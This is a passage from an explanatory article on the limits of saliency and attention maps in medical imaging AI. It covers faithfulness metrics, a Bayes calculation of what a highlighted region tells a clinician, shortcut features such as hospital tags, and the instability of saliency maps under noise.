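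Better attention maps would help with only part of this. In the Vienna thesis on chest X-rays, Šula corrects gradient-weighted attention using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a token's vector into a few active features that are easier to interpret. A patch keeps more of its score if it contains features that raise the score of the class being explained. Besides the gains on SaCo and pixel flipping, this raised Faithfulness Correlation by 9.7–43.0% across X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs. None of the three measures got worse on any dataset. The Faithfulness Correlation gains are relative, though, and can be small in absolute terms because the measure is often close to zero. A 43% gain would raise a correlation of 0.05 to only about 0.07. More importantly, all three measures compare the map with the model's behaviour, so a map could score perfectly even when the model's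 diagnosis is wrong.

### What a clinician can conclude

A highlighted abnormality adds little to a clinician's confidence if wrong predictions have similar maps. Suppose a model is right on 90% of scans, and its map falls on an abnormality in 60% of the cases it gets right and 50% of the cases it gets wrong. Seeing such a map raises the chance that the prediction is right from 90% to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 92\%.$$

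A hospital can measure these two rates on its own scans, but it has to include scans the model got wrong. A sales presentation is likely to show correct predictions with sensible maps, and those examples supply only one of the rates. Errors can be common. The transformer in Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI study was wrong on 43% of its test scans, however faithful its maps were.

An implausible map can be more useful than a convincing one. If it highlights a hospital's tag or a tube left by earlier treatment, the clinician can report that the model may be relying on that object, and an engineer can test this by editing the object out of the image and running the model again. Until someone runs that test, the map may be wrong about what the model used.

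A clinician can't rule out disease in an area just because the map is dark there. A class-specific map for pneumonia wouldn't be expected to highlight a fracture, and a missed tumour may be dark because the model failed to respond to it. Ghorbani and colleagues also warn against using a map to choose a biopsy site. In their experiments, random noise alone reordered the most salient pixels, so the exact position of the brightest point may be unreliable even where the general highlighted area is reliable.
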